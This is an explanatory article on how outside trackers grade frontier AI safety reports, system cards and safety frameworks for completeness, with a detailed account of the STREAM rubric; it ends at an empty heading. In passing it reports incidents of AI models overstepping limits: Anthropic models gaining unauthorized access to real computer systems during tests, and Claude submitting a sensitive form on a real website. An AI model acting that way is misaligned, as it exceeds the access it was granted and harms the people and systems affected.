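# How Frontier AI Safety Reports Are Graded for Completeness

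## What is being graded, and by whom

Frontier AI safety reports describe how the developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested a model for dangerous abilities, what they found and what safeguards they put in place. The developers write the reports themselves and have wide discretion over what to include. Since 2023, some outside groups and individuals, called trackers here, have graded the reports, or the companies behind them, against written lists of criteria and published the results as percentages, points or letter grades. A rubric is a list of criteria together with its scoring levels and its rules for adding up the scores.

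### The documents

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards. Developers also call it a "model card" or "safety card" (McCaslin, Alaga et al., *STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025), and the level of detail varies considerably. A current example, OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns these documents into trading cards. New cards appear often; the site lists nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026.

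In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk its models pose and why that risk is acceptable, whereas a system card mostly records results. A risk report often covers several models at once. Anthropic publishes one under that name. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in which Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing ends their developers did not intend) was low as of July.

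A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists seven names for it, including "preparedness framework" (OpenAI's term) and "responsible scaling policy" (Anthropic's). According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks usually include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the safeguards for it, a timetable for testing, and a procedure for revising the policy. Google DeepMind has updated its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies.

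System cards and risk reports, together called safety reports, describe what a developer did and concluded, while a framework sets out what the developer will do. Raters therefore need different criteria for the two. They can check a system card for how many questions a test contained, but they can only check a framework for whether the company has committed to testing, when it will test, and what will follow from the results.

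Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, many of them after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Some are now compulsory. Under SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, large frontier developers must publish a framework and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in Illinois and New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the reasoning behind the Californian law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to check.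 This makes the wording of the frameworks more important. Stelling and colleagues found the commitments in current frameworks so vague that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept them, and note that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. A company liable for breaking its own policy also has a reason to promise little, while an outside grade that rewards precise commitments gives it a reason to be specific.

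### The trackers

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), who writes that he is worried about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. He gave seven companies percentage scores in seven weighted categories, including planning and sharing information about risks. When he launched the current version in May 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores date from that year.

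SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades only safety frameworks. In its 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage, and the highest was 34%. SaferAI had already released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

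The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies, with evidence organized under 37 indicators in six domains. A panel of seven outside experts assigned letter grades based on this evidence, and Anthropic received the highest, a C+. The institute is also an advocate. In the press release for that edition, quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, said, "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff." The institute chose the indicators and collected the evidence that the panel read.

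Academics at Stanford and several other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their main models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one point each, and found an average of about 40. Many of the indicators concern subjects other than safety, such as training data, computing power, energy use or a model's effects once in use, and a company could score well on those while disclosing little about dangerous capabilities.

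STREAM is a reporting standard and does not rank developers. It lists what a system card should contain about one kind of test, namely benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) that measure a model's chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues, who include researchers at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, drew up the list after consulting 23 experts. They published version 1 in 2025, both as a template for developers and as a rubric that a third party can use to grade a single document.

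In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) replace the human rater with a system of language-model agents that collects a model's public documentation and scores its completeness in 8 weighted sections with 23 subsections. They built it partly because the documentation is organized so inconsistently. In the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they counted 947 different section names. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 of them.

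None of the three recurring gradings seems to have had a new edition since July 2026. In early December, the Future of Life Institute still presented its Summer 2026 index as the current one. The newest paper on the Stanford project's page is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025). SaferAI appears to have released no full round since its 2025 study.

AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute and the Stanford team grade companies, and SaferAI grades safety frameworks. The Atlas grades individual models, but from whatever public documentation its software can find. Of the six, only STREAM is designed to check a single system card item by item, and version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Readers will therefore usually find no grade for the completeness of a particular model's card.

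A developer's grade depends on what is being graded. The Chinese developer Z.ai has published no safety framework, so SaferAI would have no document to grade. The Future of Life Institute's panel still gave the company a D- for safety frameworks, based largely on the Chinese regulations it operates under. Grades also depend on when the evidence was collected. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI's overall C in that edition cannot reflect the Astra system card.

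### Four questions behind one grade

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that outside experts tested before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A grader could ask four questions about that sentence.

1. Is the information there? The card mentions outside testing, but perhaps not who did it, for how long or on which version of the model. This is a question about completeness: whether a report contains what the rubric asks for.
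2. Is it good enough? Two days of testing on a version that refuses most questions about pathogens would reveal little about what a patient attacker could extract. This is a question about adequacy: whether the content serves its purpose, here to support a claim that the risk is low.
3. Is it true? The experts may have found more than the developer reported.
4. Does practice match it? If the company's framework contains a promise of outside testing before every release, someone has to check the other releases as well.

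The answers to the first question and the second can differ widely. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the United Kingdom. Of the reports for 2025, 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% contained a disclosure about AI risk classed as substantive. These are ordinary listed companies writing for investors, and the models' labels agreed only moderately with human readers' labels, so the second figure is approximate. Even so, a checklist requiring only a mention of AI risk would have passed about ten times as many reports as a reader looking for substance.

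STREAM is designed to grade the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it does not cover the quality of the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. The Stanford index and the Atlas also measure disclosure. It is less clear what SaferAI's percentages measure. Stelling and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that they assessed the presence of commitments, not their quality, but in July 2025 Semafor described the top of SaferAI's scale as exemplary implementation. A reader could therefore take a score of "34%" as a measure of either which commitments are present or how well they are implemented.

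The Future of Life Institute's panel goes further and judges both adequacy and conduct. A company can do well on one and poorly on the other. According to the institute, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well as a text, but Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company. Both findings count toward the same domain grade, which in turn counts toward Meta's overall D+, so readers can't infer either finding from the overall grade.

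No tracker can do much to answer the third question. All six work mainly from public material, which the Future of Life Institute and the Stanford team supplement with what companies choose to tell them. Lawsuits and leaks sometimes contradict published claims, but otherwise outsiders have to take reported test results on trust. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions data for its diesel cars. A completeness check would not catch a false figure if the report fully described the method behind it.

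### The parts of a rubric

A criterion is one requirement in the rubric; some trackers call it an indicator. Its scoring levels are the possible scores, which may be yes or no or several steps on a scale. Its weight is its share of the total. The rater, a person or a language model, reads the document and picks a level for each criterion. The total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its criterion's weight.

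Here is an invented rubric with three criteria, all of them simplified from items in STREAM, applied to an invented system card:

| Criterion: does the card state... | Scoring levels | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| which version of the model the developer tested? | 0 or 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| how testers drew out the model's full ability? | 0, ½ or 1 | ½ | 20% | 10% |
| what test result would count as dangerous? | 0, ½ or 1 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
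| **Total** | | | **100%** | **30%** |

The card scores 30%, but that score depends heavily on the weights and the rater's judgment. With equal weights, the same three item scores would average 50%. A more generous rater who gave the second item full marks would give the card 40% under the original weights.

Now suppose the developer adds a sentence saying that a score above 90% on the test would count as dangerous. If the rubric only requires the card to name a threshold, the third item earns full marks and the total rises from 30% to 90%. If the rater has to judge whether the threshold makes sense, and finds no argument for choosing 90% over 60%, the item might earn half marks and the total would be 60%.

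Some trackers add up their criteria, but on the Future of Life Institute's panel, each expert reads the evidence for a whole domain, decides how much each indicator should count, and gives the domain a single letter grade.

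## Deciding which documents count as evidence

Graders first have to decide which documents to accept as evidence. Some accept only one, such as the system card for a particular model. Others accept a fixed set, such as every company's safety framework, or anything public, including blog posts, interviews and newspaper articles. Accepting only a few documents means the grader will miss things the developer published elsewhere, but a grader who accepts many may credit practices that the company has since dropped, and may mark information as missing only because they didn't find it.

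### One document

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) has the strictest rule, counting a detail only if the developer has put it in the system card itself. STREAM illustrates this with the human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, which readers can compare with the model's score. If a test's designers published a baseline in their own paper but the developer leaves it out of the card, the card fails the baseline criteria. The developer must state how many people took the test and what their qualifications were, and for full marks also how the testers recruited them, even if an outside group ran the baseline and described it elsewhere. The rule is meant to give outside readers the evidence in one place, so that nothing important gets lost between documents.

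The rule has a few exceptions. A developer that runs its tests with open-source software need only name the software. One that uses a public benchmark unchanged can name the benchmark and its designers' institution to earn partial credit on the question of who wrote the answer key. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that developers reuse the threat descriptions they have already written for their frameworks, so developers can sometimes follow the rule by copying a paragraph from there.

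Under this rule, a rater only has to read the card to the end to establish that a detail is missing, and anyone else can check. However, a card can score zero for a detail that a reader could quickly find by following a link. Such a score reflects what the card contains and is weak evidence of how open the company is.

### A fixed set

SaferAI has narrowed the range of documents it counts as evidence. In its first round, in 2024, it evaluated everything the companies had made public, including system cards and research papers. For the later study, Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks, for three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a system card or paper may only record what a company did at one point. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything could favour larger companies. Finally, system cards vary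 in depth even between models from the same company, which makes them difficult to score consistently.

In a 2022 paper, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If Anthropic's current framework does not mention the practice, a grader cannot tell whether the company still does it or tried it once and stopped. Under the new rule, the paper gets no credit. This is a defensible way to handle stale evidence, but it affects how the results should be read. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on the criterion for finding previously unknown kinds of risk, though some may well do more than they have promised.

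The opposite error is to credit a company for a promise it has not kept. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, which a rater who reads only frameworks would not notice.

The choice of documents can also change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other trackers also count model cards and safety research. Their ranking also leaves out six companies, including Mistral, that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not. As a result, Cohere, which did publish one, comes last with 8%.

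A rule that counts a company's framework as evidence still leaves graders a choice when the company has more than one. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues used the older Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive.

### Anything public

For the July 2026 index, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, and company leaders' interviews and testimony to governments. They also collected benchmark results, press reports, assessments by other research groups and answers from the companies that returned a questionnaire. They then prepared grading sheets for the panel that listed their findings about each company under each indicator.

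The staff therefore have considerable influence over the grades, although they assign none. To limit bias, they applied the same search procedure to every company and preferred a company's own documents to second-hand accounts. Journalism was still important because reporters had uncovered practices that the companies had not disclosed. But a company that attracts little press attention may look better than it is.

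Some of the evidence comes from other trackers. For safety frameworks, the institute drew on material that SaferAI had collected, though its own panel did the grading. For technical safety research, it started from AI Lab Watch's list, then added newer work and companies missing from the list. This avoids a lot of duplicated effort, but if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a framework, the omission could lower both its own grade and the institute's, which a reader might take for independent opinions.

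The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about its practices, so a wide search that turns up little is hard to interpret.

### Leaving the search to software

Public evidence is hard to search for because the same information appears under many different headings. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, by Mamirov and colleagues, grouped 947 section names from Hugging Face model cards by meaning, using fuzzy matching, a technique that pairs similar but not identical wording. It found 97 names for usage, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. Even the licence, usually a line or two, had eight names. Hugging Face cards cover all sorts of models, so the counts would be different for frontier system cards alone, but a program that looks for a particular heading would still miss a great deal.

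The Atlas software searches by topic. For each subsection of its rubric, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), it generates queries and sends them to a search service run by Perplexity. The service returns passages from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, with their sources. Three language models then read the passages separately, and each labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label becomes the score.

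Mamirov and colleagues chose this method because an auditor or regulator without a developer's cooperation would have to work from the same public material. The last label, "Absent", means that the models found nothing relevant in the passages, which could be because the developer published nothing or because the search missed what it published. The developer loses the same points either way, up to 4 out of 100 for jailbreaks. The vote among the three models can correct one model's misreading but not a failed search, since all three read the same passages.

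Mamirov and colleagues do not describe a second search before the software records information as absent, though they could easily afford one. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total, or about a quarter of a cent per subsection for each model.

A search can also return a document about the wrong version of a model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assembles published test results for 5,816 models. The system needed a separate step to match names, because one model might appear as either "gpt-4" or "gpt-4-0613". Software that confuses two versions of a model could credit one with tests that the developer ran only on the other.

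### Cut-off dates

A grader who accepts more than one document also needs a cut-off date for new evidence. Without one, the companies graded last would have had longer to publish. The Future of Life Institute gave the panel its grading sheets on the day of its June cut-off. Stelling and colleagues were more flexible. When a company revised its framework during the assessment period, they rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. They made no changes after the period closed.

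Developers' documents go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0, a complete rewrite that introduced regular risk reports. By July the current version was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The SaferAI score for Anthropic that readers find today is for a policy the company has since replaced.

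A grade can also miss incidents disclosed after the evidence cutoff. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration error in an outside firm's test environment let the models reach the internet. The Future of Life Institute had just added an indicator on serious safety incidents and how companies respond to them. However, it had stopped collecting evidence eight weeks before the disclosure, so neither the incidents nor Anthropic's account of them could affect the July grade.

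Graders who read a single document have a smaller version of the same problem, because developers edit their cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 opens with a list of changes made on 6 and 10 February. Most are trivial, such as correcting a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. But on 10 February Anthropic added links to a separate risk report about the model that it published that day. A grader who had saved the card on 9 February would have a copy without those links. Graders should record which version they read as well as when they read it.

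### One developer, four kinds of document

Anthropic now spreads its safety disclosures over several publications. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released on 1 September, explains the division. Each system card covers test results, the decision to release the model, and any change to the overall assessment of risk. A risk report covering all of Anthropic's models appears every three to six months. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets the rules for both system cards and risk reports. Anthropic also publishes posts between these documents. One, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic presents the post as part of an effort to publish such reports more often.

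The argument about misalignment shows what this division means for a grader. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument runs through eight numbered claims, from page 17 to the overall assessment on page 71. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later in September, has about three pages on the subject, which explain what the new model changes. Its summary says that the risk remains low and refers readers to the August report for the reasons. The practice seems to have continued. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many of these cards, calls the corresponding part of the November card a "delta", or change from an earlier assessment.

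A rater who reads only one of the cards will find a conclusion and an update, but most of the reasoning is in other documents. A rater who reads all of Anthropic's documents will find the reasoning but miss the most detailed outside criticism of it, which METR published on its website as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Only a rater who accepts any public document would count that review.

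A smaller example shows the effect on a score more clearly. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Experts averaged 0.221. A reader would want to know who these experts were, since beating 50 specialists in the right field means more than beating five generalists. In the section on the test, Anthropic gives neither their number nor their qualifications, but writes that it has described its virology tests in detail in earlier system cards.

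Suppose that one of those earlier cards does contain the number of experts, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. STREAM has a criterion for exactly this information, worth 0, ½ or 1. The same fact would then score as follows under different rules about evidence:

| Documents that count | What the rater reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The system card alone, as in STREAM | The September card | 0 |
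| Safety frameworks alone, as at SaferAI | The Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not a place for details of a single test | 0 |
| All the developer's documents | The September card, then the earlier ones | 1 |
| Anything public, collected by staff | The grading sheet | 1 if the staff found the earlier card, otherwise 0 |
| Anything public, collected by software | The passages that the search returned | 1 if they include the right page, otherwise 0 |

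Anthropic's disclosure is identical in all five rows.

Full marks in the third row might still be too generous. Anthropic says in the September card that it recently updated the test to support newer models' settings, so the earlier cards describe an older version. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the older version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful for its risk assessment, and it may be right. But a rater must decide whether the older description still applies before crediting it. SaferAI faced a similar decision with the red-teaming paper from 2022.

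### Should scattered disclosure count?

Graders have good reason to give credit wherever the information appears. A developer that describes its experts in an earlier card has told the public more than one that never describes them, and scoring both zero hides that difference. Some information also can't be in the card because the company learns it after publication. Anthropic could not have reported in June an incident that it discovered in July, and graders who ignore posts give companies no reason to publish such news before the next model comes out. Reprinting an argument that covers every model a company runs would also add dozens of pages to each card.

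Separate reports can also contain information that would otherwise stay private. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports at first, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because the company was revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose. He adds that he now has another 186 pages to read every so often, nearly all of them new.

The main argument on the other side is that most readers will not do that. The September card runs to more than 200 pages, and the August risk report brings the total to about 400, not counting the policy and the posts. Someone deciding whether a hospital or a government department should use the model is unlikely to read them all, and may not know that the other documents exist. Reuel and colleagues argue that scattered reporting burdens the people who rely on test results, because they cannot easily tell what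 a given report leaves out. If a grader finds the missing detail after an afternoon's search and awards full marks, the score does not show how much searching a reader would have to do.

Searching widely also rarely turns up a second source to confirm a result. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark that Reuel and colleagues examined, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. A rater who accepts any public source will then have to choose between conflicting figures, often without enough detail about the tests to know which is better.

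Which position is stronger depends on what the grade is meant to measure. If it measures a company's openness, ignoring a public document is hard to justify. STREAM's rule is better for grading a system card, because the people who most need the card will read nothing else. A reasonable compromise would be to give partial credit when the card links to the exact page where the detail appears, but not when it refers generally to "prior system cards" or links to the front page of a 186-page report. For the virology test, though, the developer could just as easily copy the number of experts and their qualifications into the new card in one sentence.

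## Checklists that score whether information is present

Once graders have decided which documents count, they need a list of things to look for. The simplest entry is a presence item, for which they give credit if a particular piece of information appears in the documents. For the virology test in Anthropic's September card, a presence item might be whether the card says how many experts took the test. Graders do not have to decide whether there were enough experts.

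Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no items on whether particular information is present. STREAM also uses such items, but it sets two levels of detail for each and gives half a point for reaching only the lower one.

### Stanford's yes-or-no indicators

Each Stanford indicator has a name, a brief definition, notes on what a company would have to disclose, and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Most of the definitions are short questions, such as "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" or "Is the amount of compute used in the model's final training run disclosed?" Two members of the team compare the company's disclosures with the notes. The company gets one point if its disclosures meet the requirements in the notes and zero if they don't.

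Wan and colleagues wrote 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens once people are using it. Only five are listed under risks, and they cover whether the developer lists the risks it considered, tests for them before release, publishes the code and prompts behind those tests, names the outside bodies that tested the model before release, and names any testers it hired.

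How hard a point is to earn depends mostly on the notes. In earlier editions, a company earned the point for describing its model's capabilities with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues concluded that some of the disclosures they had rewarded were useless, and they give the example of a company saying that its language model is capable of "text generation". The company now has to list the capabilities it specifically worked to improve during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training in which developers refine its behaviour. They also tightened the rule on whether outsiders could repeat a test. A developer can no longer earn that point with a general description of the method and has to publish the code and prompts. (Changes like these also make it harder to compare scores between editions.)

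A yes-or-no item can hide partial disclosure when it covers several facts. To earn the point for one indicator, a company must disclose all the basic properties of its model, including the kinds of input and output it handles, its size, its components and its architecture. According to Stanford CRFM, six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points on any of the indicators for basic model information. OpenAI therefore gets the same score on this indicator as a company that discloses none of these properties, even though its o3 model is publicly known to accept text and images, as Wan and colleagues list in their own table of models.

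A company can also earn a point without publishing the information in the definition. Some developers train their models on another company's computers and may not know how much energy this took. Wan and colleagues now award the point if the developer says it lacks the figure and names the company that has it. They generally do the same when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the contract. This is fair to a developer that doesn't have the figure, but readers may not find an energy figure even when the developer earned the point for energy use.

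Some points are much easier to earn than others. Naming the provider of its computing power earns a company one point, and nine of the 13 companies did so. Wan and colleagues describe this information as especially easy to disclose. Disclosing how far training data overlaps with test questions is also worth one point, but no company did so adequately. Readers need this information to interpret a test score, because a model that has seen the questions before may only be remembering the answers.

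### STREAM's two levels

STREAM's 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Number of criteria | What one of them covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | An example question from the test, with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version of the model that the developer tested |
| Model performance | 3 | The uncertainty of the scores and the number of test runs |
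| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did on the same test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by trying different prompts or giving it tools. A rater applies the first five groups to each chemical or biological test in the card. The last group concerns the developer's overall conclusions, so the rater can apply it once per card.

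For each criterion, McCaslin and colleagues list the minimum information a card must contain and the further details that count toward full credit. A card gets no points if it lacks any of the minimum, half a point if it contains all of it, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details.

Suppose a developer gives its model open-ended questions about laboratory work, and three biologists mark each answer. One STREAM criterion covers how far the markers agreed, because frequent disagreement can mean that the questions or the marking instructions are unclear. The developer could handle this in three ways:

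- The card describes the three biologists but does not mention whether they agreed. It scores 0.
- The card says that the markers generally agreed. It scores ½, since the minimum is only some statement about the level of agreement.
- The card reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. This statistic measures agreement after allowing for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce. The card scores 1, as long as it also mentions any disagreement that could affect the assessment of risk.

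If a test has too few questions for a statistic to be suitable, the developer can still earn the full point by saying so and describing the disagreements in words.

A card that reported an alpha of 0.3 would also score 1. The markers would have agreed only a little more than chance, so a reader would have good reason to distrust the results. But the reader could make that judgment from the card, and STREAM is meant to reward developers for making this possible. For the same reason, developers can earn full credit by admitting that they did not do something. When a language model marks the answers, for instance, the developer should report whether it compared the model's marks with those of human experts or another model. A developer that made no such comparison can earn the full point by saying so and briefly explaining why.

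A card that omits any part of the minimum scores 0, even if it reports a lot of other relevant information. For example, a card might give the qualifications of the experts in a human baseline and explain at length how the developer recruited them, but not say how many there were. It scores 0 because the number is part of the minimum, while a card with only the number and the qualifications scores ½. The wording of the rule is not quite consistent here. McCaslin and colleagues describe a zero as the score for a card that lacks most of the relevant information, which is not true of the first card. But they also require every part of the minimum for half a point, so a rater who follows the rule closely must give that card a 0.

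A finer scale would avoid some of this. Reuel and colleagues built a system that assembles published test results and checks the documentation of each benchmark against 28 fields (the match with STREAM's number is apparently a coincidence). Partly completed fields get a fraction of the credit, and the system shows a score between 0 and 1 with the number of missing fields. Reuel and colleagues publish no letter grades, pass marks or rankings based on this score, because they want to show what developers chose to report without imposing a particular standard. A score of 0.7 is harder to interpret than a list of what is missing, so the count of missing fields may be more useful.

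STREAM's criteria also differ greatly in how much information they cover, though each is worth one point. In the detailed version for raters, McCaslin and colleagues break each criterion into separate pieces of information. The criterion on the number of questions has three, two of which apply only if the developer used part of a longer test. The criterion on elicitation techniques has twelve, including the prompts, the tools, the limits on how long the model could work and the settings that control how random its answers are.

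Other information is required only where it applies, and a rater often can't tell whether it does. For example, a developer that recruited all its experts from one research group should disclose this in the card, because those experts' scores may not be typical. If the developer leaves this out, the card looks the same as one from a developer that recruited more widely. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often miss such omissions, and that the omissions may not affect the score.

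### Does one missing item make a card inadequate?

McCaslin and colleagues consider that a card gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all 28 criteria. They included the half point, which does not count as a pass, to recognize honest but incomplete efforts and because incomplete information can still be useful.

"All 28" has to mean all the criteria that apply. Six criteria cover how open-ended answers are graded, so they do not apply to a multiple-choice test. Three others apply only if the developer compared the model with people, and two only if it did not. A multiple-choice test with no human baseline therefore has 19 applicable criteria.

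The argument for the strict view is that McCaslin and colleagues chose each criterion because they thought outsiders would need the information to understand, question or repeat the test. Even if a card fully describes the questions, the marking and the experts, one omission can make the result hard to interpret. For example, if the card leaves out whether the tested model's safeguards were on, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model didn't know the answers or refused to give them.

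Not every criterion is essential in this way. For full credit under results interpretation, a developer must say how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, explain why, and tentatively estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold. Such a forecast would help governments plan, but a biologist wouldn't need it to check whether the test was sound. On the strict view, a card that lacks only the forecast still fails, just like one that lacks the number of questions.

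The strict view works well as a target for developers, because it shows exactly what a complete card would contain, and they can use McCaslin and colleagues' three-page template to write one. It is less helpful when both cards a reader is choosing between fail. In that case, the reader would learn more from the scores on individual criteria.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports the first published results. It applies STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies released these cards between 16 April and 27 June 2025, before STREAM came out in August, so they could not have written them with the standard in mind.

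Reed and colleagues used only one card per company. They considered only companies that had promised to test their models for chemical and biological risks and had published enough about those tests for a useful comparison. Some other developers had published no card for their main model, or one with too little information. The three cards they used were among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was.

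For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately checked the card against every applicable criterion and noted the passages that supported their scores. Only one researcher did this at first for the Gemini card, for lack of time. All three then agreed on the scores and sent them to the companies for comment.

No test came close to full marks. The best-documented test in the o3 card was ProtocolQA, which covers errors in laboratory protocols. The card at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to that test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The highest count for any test in the Claude 4 card was 11 of 23, for a group of biology tests called LAB-Bench. The highest in the Gemini card was 5 of 19. These counts include criteria that earned only half a point, so the actual scores may be lower.

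The difference between the two tests in the o3 card is notable because the same company wrote up both in the same document. A single score for the card would not show this difference.

Reed and colleagues also took the highest score that any test in any of the cards achieved on each criterion, and called this the best current practice. On this measure, the cards at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. (The total is 23 rather than 28 apparently because they counted alternatives, such as marking by people and marking by a model, as one.) These results combine the best parts of all three cards, and no company's own card was this good. They show how much each developer could improve by copying the others.

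All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, which show how much a score might vary by chance, but left out the scores of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but left out confidence intervals. Each omitted something that at least one competitor had published about much the same test, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the omissions. Some gaps would take minutes to fill. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

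None of the cards met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. One of these requires an example question. The Claude 4 card describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps to make them. Without an example, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, and a high score would mean something very different in each case. Developers may worry that publishing a question would reveal dangerous information or that the questions would end up in future models' training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the sensitive parts, as OpenAI did in 2024, and that one example would leave the rest of the test private.

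Another of the seven is about elicitation. Many cards include some basic information about how the developer prompted the model or what tools it had, but apparently none of the three included everything in the minimum. Developers might withhold these details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers. In that case, Reed and colleagues suggest sharing them with an independent body that can publicly confirm that the work was sound.

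The last main example from Reed and colleagues is the evidence that would have led the developer to conclude that the model was more dangerous. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but had not explained how results on several tests would combine to change its overall assessment. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a formula. They would still like the developer to publish in advance a set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk, and say it could revise that set later.

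Some of these zeros are more informative than others. A zero for example questions means the card contains none, while a zero for elicitation or for changing the conclusion can mean the card contains some relevant information but not enough.

The counts describe three cards from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues warn that they may not represent current practice. They recommended that others repeat the exercise on newer cards, but nobody seems to have published such a follow-up. Their impression in October 2025 was that reporting had become more detailed over time. Some cards have since grown to hundreds of pages, though length is a poor guide to whether the missing items have been added.

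### What presence items do well, and what they miss

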